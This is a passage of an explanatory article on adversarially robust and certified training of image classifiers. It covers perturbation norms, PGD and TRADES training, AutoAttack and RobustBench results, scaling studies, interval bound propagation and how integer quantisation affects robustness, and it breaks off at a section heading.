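# Adversarially robust training of neural networks, and why it was built for floating-point arithmetic

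## What robustness means and which arithmetic the network runs on

Adversarially robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks to keep their answer when somebody deliberately changes the input by a small amount. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture, return one score per class, and choose the class with the highest score. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how such a network can classify a picture correctly but misclassify a copy that looks the same to a person. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture an adversarial example. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) puts the size of the necessary change at a few percent per pixel for most modern classifiers.

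Some training methods produce networks that resist the attacks their developers tried. Others produce networks for which a computer can prove that no attack up to a certain size succeeds. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on networks that compute in 32-bit floating point, which approximates the real numbers closely. Many networks in phones, cameras and cars compute in 8-bit integers, which are a much coarser approximation. Whether robustness carries over from floating point to integers depends on how robustness is defined and how the hardware computes.

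### Robustness at a point

Every definition of robustness limits how much an adversary may change the input, because without a limit the adversary could swap one picture for another. The usual limit is a ball around the original input x, containing all inputs x′ whose distance from x is at most the radius ε. The distance depends on the choice of norm. The l∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest entry in absolute value, so an l∞ ball lets the adversary change all pixels at once, each independently by up to ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so an l2 ball limits the overall size of the perturbation, which the adversary can spread across many pixels or concentrate in one place.

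A budget of a given size allows very different changes in the two norms. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 2/255 is a change of about 0.008 in l∞ and about 0.43 in l2. An adversary with an l2 budget of 0.43 could instead change one channel of one pixel by almost half its full range. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted l∞ as a natural starting point and left better measures of similarity to later research. Most of the field still uses l∞.

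A network is robust at x, for a given norm and radius, if it assigns the same class to every input in the ball of that radius around x. The margin is the score of the class predicted at x minus the highest score of any other class, and the network is robust at x if the margin stays above zero throughout the ball. When measuring accuracy, the margin must use the correct class instead, because a network can assign the same wrong class to every input in the ball.

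### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put the adversary inside this problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The E stands for the average over inputs and labels. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss small. The formula is attractive because solving it would give a guarantee. With the usual cross-entropy loss, for instance, a worst-case value below log 2 means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no permitted perturbation can fool it there.

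Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, so the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Robust training therefore approximates the maximum, either from below or from above.

An attack supplies a lower bound. Any perturbed input that somebody finds inside the ball has some loss, and the worst loss is at least that. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss in steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. A verifier supplies an upper bound. It computes limits that the scores cannot cross for any input in the ball, usually by pushing whole ranges of values through the network, and the worst loss is at most what those limits allow:

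loss at the attack's best point ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ loss computed from the verifier's limits

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Verification can also fail on a robust network if the bounds it computes are too loose.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the network is not robust, and complete if it always reaches a decision, with either a proof or a counterexample. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use a weaker definition of completeness, under which a method is complete if it answers "true" whenever the network is robust. By that definition, an attack that answers "robust" after finding nothing is complete, though not sound. The discussion below uses the stronger definition, as Lechner and colleagues do. Verifiers that are complete in this stronger sense commonly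 use branch and bound. They calculate easily computed bounds for the whole ball, and where these are too loose, they split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a sound verifier has produced a certificate, a proof that no input within the radius changes the answer. The true share of robust inputs lies between certified and adversarial accuracy.

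*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) shows how wide that gap can be, reporting all three quantities for networks of one design trained with many methods. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ radius of 2/255, a network trained on PGD attacks reached a natural accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier certified none of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds for each. The network may well be robust on most of those 72%, but nobody can prove it with a practical amount of computation. A second network, trained on a mixture of attack losses and computed bounds, reached 78.82% natural, 67.69% adversarial and 64.41% certified accuracy. Its natural accuracy was about ten points lower, but the gap between its adversarial and certified accuracy was only about three points.

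### One network, three functions

All of this treats the network as a function f, and a proof about f applies only to the function the verifier analysed. Lechner and colleagues make this point with a notation that interprets the same weights over the real numbers, in 32-bit floating point, or in k-bit integers, which gives three different functions.

The real-arithmetic network is the one described in textbooks, which computes without rounding. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With the usual activation functions, the network's output is continuous, so a small enough change in the input causes an arbitrarily small change in the score. The output also has a gradient almost everywhere.

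Floating point stores a number as ±m × 2^e, where the significand m holds the digits and the exponent e places the binary point. The 32-bit format, float32, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the significand. Its precision is 24 bits because the leading digit of a normal binary significand is always 1 and doesn't need to be stored. The spacing between representable numbers increases with the exponent, from about 0.0000001 just above 1 to about 0.00006 just below 1,000, so rounding errors grow and shrink with the numbers. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) state the rule behind most error analysis in *Floating-point arithmetic*. Except at the extremes of the range, the computed result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division equals the exact result times (1 + δ). For float32 with rounding to nearest, δ is at most 2⁻²⁴ in size, or about six parts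 in a hundred million.

Floating-point arithmetic approximates real arithmetic closely but not exactly, and its results can depend on the order of operations. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision, because the first rounding removes the 1, but equals 1 in double precision. Hardware that adds in parallel may use its own order, which can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network from the deployed network, which is the function a particular machine computes with its own number format, rounding and order of operations.

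A theorem about networks in real arithmetic may not hold in floating-point arithmetic, or the reverse. In real arithmetic, a network whose activation function leaves its input unchanged can only compute linear functions plus a constant, however many layers it has. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that a floating-point network with the same activation can reproduce any target function on the floating-point inputs between −1 and 1, up to the rounding of the target's values, because rounding makes the network nonlinear. Nobody would build a network this way, and in ordinary use a network computes nearly the same function in either arithmetic, which is why most researchers have felt free to reason about networks in real arithmetic while running them in floating point.

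### Numbers on a fixed grid

Integer hardware has no exponent, and the simplest scheme for it, fixed-point arithmetic, reserves F bits of every number for the fraction. The stored integer divided by 2^F approximates the real value (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020, *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*). With four fractional bits, representable values are 1/16 apart, so 0.30 is stored as round(0.30 × 16) = round(4.8) = 5, which stands for 5/16 = 0.3125.

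The error here is 0.0125, about 4% of the value. In float32 it would be around 0.00000001. The grid has the same spacing everywhere, so small numbers lose the most relative precision. For example, 0.02 becomes round(0.32) = 0. A signed 8-bit number with four fractional bits runs from −8 to 7.9375, and anything beyond that range saturates, meaning the hardware sets it to the nearest limit.

Practical systems choose the step more freely. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) described the scheme that Google adopted in its TensorFlow Lite software. A stored integer q stands for the real number S(q − Z), where the scale S is the step of the grid and the zero-point Z is the integer that represents zero exactly. Each array of weights and each array of activations (the values that pass from layer to layer)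 has its own S and Z.

1. It multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights, after subtracting the zero-points, and adds up the products together with the bias in a 32-bit integer. The extra width leaves room for the sum, so this step introduces no error.
2. It rescales the sum to the grid of the output. The factor is M = S₁S₂/S₃, with the scales of the weights, the inputs and the outputs in that order. M is usually not an integer, so the hardware carries it out as an integer multiplication followed by a shift of the bits to the right.
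3. It rounds the result to the nearest integer.
4. It adds the output's zero-point and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 255. If that range starts at real zero, the clamp does the work of ReLU as well.

For example, a neuron with inputs 0.30 and 1.20, weights 0.70 and 0.45, and bias 0.10 outputs 0.21 + 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.85 in real arithmetic. On a grid of sixteenths, the inputs become 5 and 19 and the weights 11 and 7. Jacob and colleagues keep the bias on the finer grid of the products, here 1/256, so it becomes 26. The sum is 55 + 133 + 26 = 214. Rescaling by 1/16 gives 13.375, which rounds to 13, or 0.8125. If the first input rises to 0.34, the real output rises to 0.878 and the integer output stays the same. At 0.35, the input rounds to 6 instead of 5, and the integer output jumps to 14, or 0.875. This last change of 0.01 in the input moves the real output by 0.007 and the integer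 output by 0.0625, nearly nine times as much.

The integer network is thus a step function, constant almost everywhere with sudden jumps. This complicates an argument that rests on small changes having small effects, because some perturbations stay within a flat region and have no effect, while others cross a jump and have a disproportionately large one.

The exact shape of the staircase depends on how the hardware rounds and when it adds the bias. Giacobbe and colleagues model hardware that cuts off the fraction instead of rounding to nearest, and that adds the bias after the rescaling. Lechner and colleagues always round down. The same integers can give different answers under the three rules, so a certificate for "the 8-bit network" has to specify the rule used. Integers are easier to reason about than floating point in one respect, because integer sums are exact and come out the same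 in any order as long as the wide accumulator does not overflow. Zhao, Liu and Li (2020), in *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks*, give this consistency across platforms as one reason to use integer networks.

### Two ways to get an integer network

Post-training quantisation converts a finished floating-point network. The engineer picks a scale for each array of weights, runs sample inputs through the network to find the range of the activations, and rounds the values. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) found in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are typically used. The choice of range is a compromise between fine steps and covering large values. If activations mostly lie between 0 and 2 but occasionally reach 20, an 8-bit grid that covers everything has a step of 0.08, while one that stops at 2 has a step of 0.008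 but clips the rare larger values.

This is often enough to preserve natural accuracy at 8 bits. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Nagel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 76.07% for the network ResNet50 in floating point and 75.87% after conversion. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones, fell from 71.72% to 70.99%. These figures are for unperturbed pictures only, and Giacobbe and colleagues showed that the same conversion does not reliably preserve robustness.

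Quantisation-aware training lets the network adapt to the grid while it learns. In the forward pass, the software rounds and clamps weights and activations as the device will, though it still runs on floating-point hardware. It also keeps a floating-point copy of the weights, because training changes them by tiny amounts that rounding to a coarse grid would erase. The gain is largest at very low precision. In experiments by Nagel and colleagues, MobileNetV2 with 4-bit weights and activations scored below 1% when they had only set the ranges, and about 66% after quantisation-aware training.

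Training needs gradients, but rounding is a staircase function, with a slope of zero on every flat part and an undefined slope at every step. The chain rule multiplies slopes together, so a single rounding operation removes the training signal for every weight before it. The standard remedy is the straight-through gradient, which *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) traces to Bengio and colleagues in 2013. The forward pass rounds as usual, and the backward pass treats the rounding as if it had a derivative of 1. The clamp keeps its true derivative, so the combined slope is 1 for values inside the representable range and 0 for values outside it, and a saturated value sends no training signal back. The result is the gradient of a smoothed approximation of the network that actually runs. This works well enough in ordinary training, where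 the gradient only has to point in a useful direction.

### Why devices use integers

Lower precision saves memory and energy and makes the network faster. Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for weights and activations by a factor of four, and Nagel and colleagues estimate that it cuts the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of sixteen. Moving and multiplying data account for most of the energy a network uses in operation, so both reductions matter on battery-powered devices.

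According to *Physics at the Edge* (2026), Google's Coral Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, performs up to 4 trillion operations a second on about 2 watts. It handles only 8-bit integers, so a float32 network must be quantised before it can run there. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) describes 16-bit floating point as the common choice on small graphics processors such as NVIDIA's Jetson, and 8-bit integers on dedicated neural-network chips such as the Coral. According to *INT v.s. FP* (2025), recent hardware for large models has been moving towards low-bit floating point, even though a matrix unit for an 8-bit integer format uses 37% less energy than one for the comparable 8-bit floating-point format.

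### The inputs are finite too

The network's input is already discrete. An ordinary image file stores each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the software usually divides by 255. An l∞ radius of 2/255 therefore allows a channel with the value 100 to take only the values 98, 99, 100, 101 or 102. A channel has five possible values away from the ends of the range and three at 0 or 255.

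The ball around a picture contains infinitely many points in real arithmetic, but only finitely many of them are pictures that an image file can hold. There are still too many to check one by one, since a CIFAR-10 picture with no channel value near the ends of its range has 5^3072 neighbours, a number with more than 2,100 digits. Lechner and colleagues use the finiteness to build a verifier for integer networks that always finishes. It keeps splitting the ball into smaller boxes, and it must stop, at the latest, when each box contains a single picture. Verifiers for real arithmetic usually cover the whole continuous ball, including points that no image file can hold. A proof for the whole ball also covers the actual pictures, provided the deployed network computes the function in the proof, but a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no picture.

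The network's first grid determines whether those five values stay distinct. If the network takes the pixels as they are, with a step of 1/255, all five do. On the grid of sixteenths from the earlier example, the radius of 2/255 is only an eighth of a step. Most channels would then round to the same integer whatever the adversary did, and the few close to a rounding boundary would move by a full sixteenth, eight times the radius used in training.

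## Training on the worst inputs an attack can find

Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula with the worst perturbation an attack can find in a fixed number of steps. For each batch of training images, the software attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack starts from scratch for the next batch because the weights have changed.

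### One round of attack and update

The attack is usually PGD. For an l∞ ball of radius ε it computes

δ⁰ = a random point in the ball

δᵗ = clip( δᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δᵗ⁻¹, y)), −ε, ε )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every pixel moves by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. The clip projects the result back into the ball by limiting every entry to between −ε and ε. Implementations also keep the pixels themselves between 0 and 1.

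Take a classifier that computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ from an input (x₁, x₂) and predicts class +1 when s is positive. The input (0.60, 0.30) belongs to class +1 and scores 0.30, so its loss, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), is 0.554. Let ε be 0.10 and α be 0.04.

1. The random start is, say, δ⁰ = (−0.07, 0.02). The input becomes (0.53, 0.32), the score falls to 0.10 and the loss rises to 0.644.
2. The gradient of the loss at that point is (−0.95, 1.43), so the signs are −1 and +1.
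3. Adding 0.04 times the signs gives (−0.11, 0.06).
4. The first entry lies outside the ball, and the projection cuts it back to −0.10. The input is now (0.50, 0.36), with a score of −0.08 and a loss of 0.734, and the classifier gets it wrong.

A second step moves the other entry to its limit, which gives the input (0.50, 0.40) and a score of −0.20. This is exactly the worst case, because the lowest score of a linear classifier in the ball is its score at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.30 − 0.10 × 5. No such formula exists for a deep network, and PGD may stop at a point that is worst only in its neighbourhood.

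One step of gradient descent on the loss at (0.50, 0.40), with a learning rate of 1, moves the weights from (2, −3) to about (2.27, −2.78). The original input then scores 0.53, and the lowest score anywhere in the ball is about 0.03, so the classifier is now robust at that input. A real training run repeats this over many thousands of batches, and each update can undo part of what earlier updates achieved for other images.

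### Two changes to the loss

Plain adversarial training computes its loss on attacked images only. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains on the original image too and adds a penalty for changing the answer:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The vector p(x) holds the network's class probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the classes of p(x) · log(p(x) / p(x + δ)), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term of the loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the penalty is 1.13 and makes up most of the loss, even though the network classified both images correctly. A larger β usually raises adversarial accuracy but lowers natural accuracy.

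The attack in TRADES tries to maximize the divergence between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images, instead of the classification loss. The random start is necessary here because the two outputs are identical at the original image, so the gradient of the divergence is zero there. The penalty does not use the label, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends the worst case to the weights:

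min over θ of max over v of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation v may change each layer's weights by at most a fraction γ of their norm, typically about half a percent. The software first finds δ with PGD, then finds v by taking a gradient step on the weights that raises the loss, and computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights. It applies this gradient to the original weights and discards v. The purpose is to find weights around which the loss stays low, because such weights tend to do better on images outside the training set. The method works with the plain adversarial loss or with TRADES.

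### Steps, data and network size

The attack's steps must together be long enough to cross the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) follows the common CIFAR-10 recipe of ten steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. These can add up to 20/255, more than the ball's width of 16/255. For ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five steps of 2/255. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

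More training images help a lot. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published networks with a standard set of attacks, has two entries for adversarial weight perturbation on CIFAR-10. The network trained only on the standard images has an adversarial accuracy of 56.17% and a natural accuracy of 85.36%. A smaller network trained with additional images has an adversarial accuracy of 60.04% and a natural accuracy of 88.25%. Since 2021, many of the best entries have added synthetic images from generative models.

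Larger networks also tend to have higher adversarial accuracy. Three RobustBench entries from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), each using 100 million synthetic images, reached 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% in order of increasing size. On ImageNet, a 2023 recipe reached 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70% with four increasing sizes of the ConvNeXt design, according to the tables in *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Natural accuracy also rose with size in both series.

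### Collapse and overfitting

The attack accounts for most of the computation in training, so an obvious way to reduce that computation is to take a single step of about the size of the radius. This can still produce a robust network. *Fast is better than free* (2020) used one step from a random start, and its network has an adversarial accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of a larger network trained with Mądry and colleagues' multi-step method.

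One-step training can also collapse. A single large step finds the worst point only if the loss keeps rising along the way. The network can learn to curve its loss so that the full step overshoots and lands on a harmless point, while points partway along still fool it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 2/255, a network trained with one-step attacks had a natural accuracy of 90.81% and an adversarial accuracy of 74.72%. At 12/255, these were 80.23% and 0.00%. A random start did not prevent the collapse at that radius, but a variant with more noise before the step reached an adversarial accuracy of 30.17%. The collapse can be easy to miss in the training log because accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or even jumps. Running a many-step attack on a few held-out batches after every epoch reveals the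 collapse immediately.

Robust overfitting is slower and affects multi-step training as well. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Adversarial accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines. The standard remedy is to measure adversarial accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the weights from the peak. Rice and colleagues' plain PGD training, stopped this way, scores 53.42% on RobustBench, about the same as the 53.08% of TRADES, though they used a wider network. Some of the apparent gains from new losses may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

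Other remedies make the training images harder to memorise. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that labels which put all the probability on one class contribute to robust overfitting, and that softer labels reduce it. In the training runs for their scaling laws, Bartoldson and colleagues combined softened labels with so many synthetic images that almost none was repeated.

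### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

An attack that follows gradients can fail because the network is robust or because the gradients are useless. In the second case, called gradient masking, the gradient may be zero because the input sits on a flat part of the function, or it may point in a misleading direction because the loss is jagged or random. Adversarial examples still exist, and another attack can find them.

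One defence on RobustBench, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input can abruptly change which activations are kept, so the gradient carries little information about nearby inputs. The defence had an adversarial accuracy of 18.50% under the standard attacks. Repeated runs of a gradient-free attack, together with a restarted PGD, lowered that to 7.40%. Gradient masking can also arise without any unusual component. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, reports a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES itself masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

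Several symptoms point to masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- An attack that only sees the network's scores beats one that uses its gradients.
- Perturbations computed on a different network work better than those computed on the network itself.
- Accuracy stays well above zero even when the radius is large enough to turn any picture into uniform grey.

The strength of an attack also depends on the arithmetic. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found attacks computed in 32-bit floating point to be significantly stronger than the same attacks in 16-bit, probably because a confident network has very small gradients, which the 16-bit format can round to zero. Rounding inside an integer network removes gradients altogether.

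### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Developers who test their own defence have little incentive to tune the attack well. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of the tuning by running four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size when progress stalls.
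- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that divides a difference between scores by the spread of the highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss, so an overconfident network cannot shrink its gradient to nothing.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients.

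Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published defences and found lower adversarial accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

Even for sound methods, accuracy is often substantially higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the standard recipe. Its adversarial accuracy was 49.12% under 20 steps of PGD, 47.51% under 100 steps and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Adding their own module raised accuracy by 9.5 points against 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 points against AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a set of RobustBench's ImageNet networks and measured accuracies about two to six points higher under 100-step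 PGD than under AutoAttack. The choice of loss explains part of the difference. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD on a margin-based loss, and report that this attack typically comes within about one point of AutoAttack.

RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, runs AutoAttack on every entry. It accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust. An integer network breaks the first rule in the form that runs on a device.

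Fixed attacks can still miss weaknesses, so RobustBench also invites attacks designed for a particular defence and publishes the lowest accuracy anyone has found. These attacks have changed the ranking at the top of its leaderboard. MeanSparse, an addition to a finished network that flattens small variations in its activations, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the flattening with a smoother function in the backward pass, much as the straight-through gradient does for rounding, reduced this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the network scores without MeanSparse. The accuracy of another defence, built on a neural differential equation, fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when attackers used perturbations computed on the ordinary network from which it was derived.

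### Where the records stand

The table shows selected RobustBench entries, with the lowest adversarial accuracy known for each.

| Test set and radius | Training | Date | Natural accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Weight perturbation | 2020 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
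| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 300 million synthetic images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | One-step attacks | 2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR, a large vision transformer | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

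The first three rows use the same network design, but TRADES used a slightly smaller radius of 0.031. The last row for each test set is the leaderboard's top entry, and neither is recent. When *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued the leaderboard's 186 robust networks, the newest CIFAR-10 entry was from 2024. The leaderboard is also incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported about 71% at the same radius after adversarial training on a web-scale collection of images, but it is missing from the ImageNet table.

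Robust networks are less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. For about half of the 186 networks, no published figure existed for the exact design, so Bunzel used the figure for a related design. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was similar when only exact matches were counted, at 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the average loss was 17.47 points. The leaderboard's ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet classifies 76.52% of unperturbed pictures correctly and none under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 classifies 64.02% of unperturbed pictures correctly and 34.96% under attack.

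### How far scale goes

To find out whether more computation would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets, a standard design for image classification, with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures of varying quality. They fitted the loss under attack with the formula

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that would remain however large both became. Better pictures lower both B and E. With good pictures, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate. The previous record holder was too large for its data by this measure. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, beat its 267 million by about one point.

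The formula also predicts that adversarial accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the paper equates to 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. To find the reason for the limit, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network had got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had removed the object or made it look like another class. If people classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result suggests that some changes permitted at 8/255 alter the correct answer for CIFAR-10 pictures, although the definition of robustness assumes that none do.

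Studies in other settings found an effect in the same direction, though not of the same size. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. At a radius of 4/255, the ordinary version scored close to zero on captioning and question answering, and versions with more adversarial training did much better. The version with the most adversarial training had both web-scale adversarial pretraining and a larger training radius, so the comparison does not isolate scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 mostly ordinary networks under visible changes such as overlaid patterns. A tenfold increase in network size lowered the success rate of these attacks by 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. Those changes have no fixed radius, so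 the figures are weak evidence about l∞ robustness.

### Why a high score is not a certificate

Even the top score of 73.71% is based on attacks failing, and each attack tests at most a few thousand points in the ball. Training does not rule out a small region between those points where the network's answer changes. The corrections to MeanSparse and the differential-equation defence show that a careful standard test can miss such regions.

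Fixed test images understate the problem in one respect. Someone attacking a deployed system can use more computation on one picture than a benchmark uses on thousands, and can design the attack for that system's network.

A verifier can seldom establish how robust a network is after PGD training, because it certifies almost no inputs for networks of useful size. RobustBench contains one entry trained with a verifier's bounds in the loss, a five-layer network from 2020. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its adversarial accuracy is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its natural accuracy is 44.73%.

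## Training on computed bounds

Adversarial training leaves a network hard to verify because its loss does not depend on how tightly the scores can be bounded. Certified training instead computes a verifier's upper bound on the worst loss for each image and adjusts the weights to lower it. A low enough bound also certifies that no allowed perturbation of the image changes the network's correct classification.

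The software has to recompute the bounds for every image at every update, so they must be quick to compute. The usual choice is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Matthew Mirman and colleagues used for training in 2018. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues turned it into a method that beat more sophisticated ones.

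### Intervals through a layer

IBP keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron. At the input, these are x − ε and x + ε. Linear layers are easier to handle using the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2.

A linear layer computes Wv + b. Any v in the box equals μ + d, where each entry of d lies between −r and r, so

Wv + b = (Wμ + b) + Wd

Only Wd varies. Its i-th entry is the sum of Wᵢⱼdⱼ over all inputs j, and this is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ. The largest value is therefore the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and the smallest is its negative. This gives

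new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, so an activation σ simply turns the limits l and u into σ(l) and σ(u).

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

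### Where the slack comes from

The function f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1, is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output.

1. The input has centre 0 and radius 1.
2. The hidden neurons compute x + 1 and x. Their centres are 1 and 0, both radii are 1, and the intervals are [0, 2] and [−1, 1].
3. ReLU turns these into [0, 2] and [0, 1], with centres 1 and 0.5 and radii 1 and 0.5.
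4. The output weights are 1 and −1. The centre is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the radius is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the output interval is [−1, 2].

The true range of f is [0, 1]. When x is negative, the subtracted term is zero and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is positive, f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1.

Each step was exact for each neuron taken alone. The error arises because IBP does not account for both hidden neurons depending on the same x. Its upper limit of 2 combines ReLU(x + 1) at x = 1 with ReLU(x) at some x below zero, and its lower limit of −1 combines ReLU(x + 1) at x = −1 with ReLU(x) at x = 1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such combinations as individually feasible but not jointly realisable. The error compounds in a deep network because every layer starts from a box that already contains impossible combinations.

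### From limits to a loss

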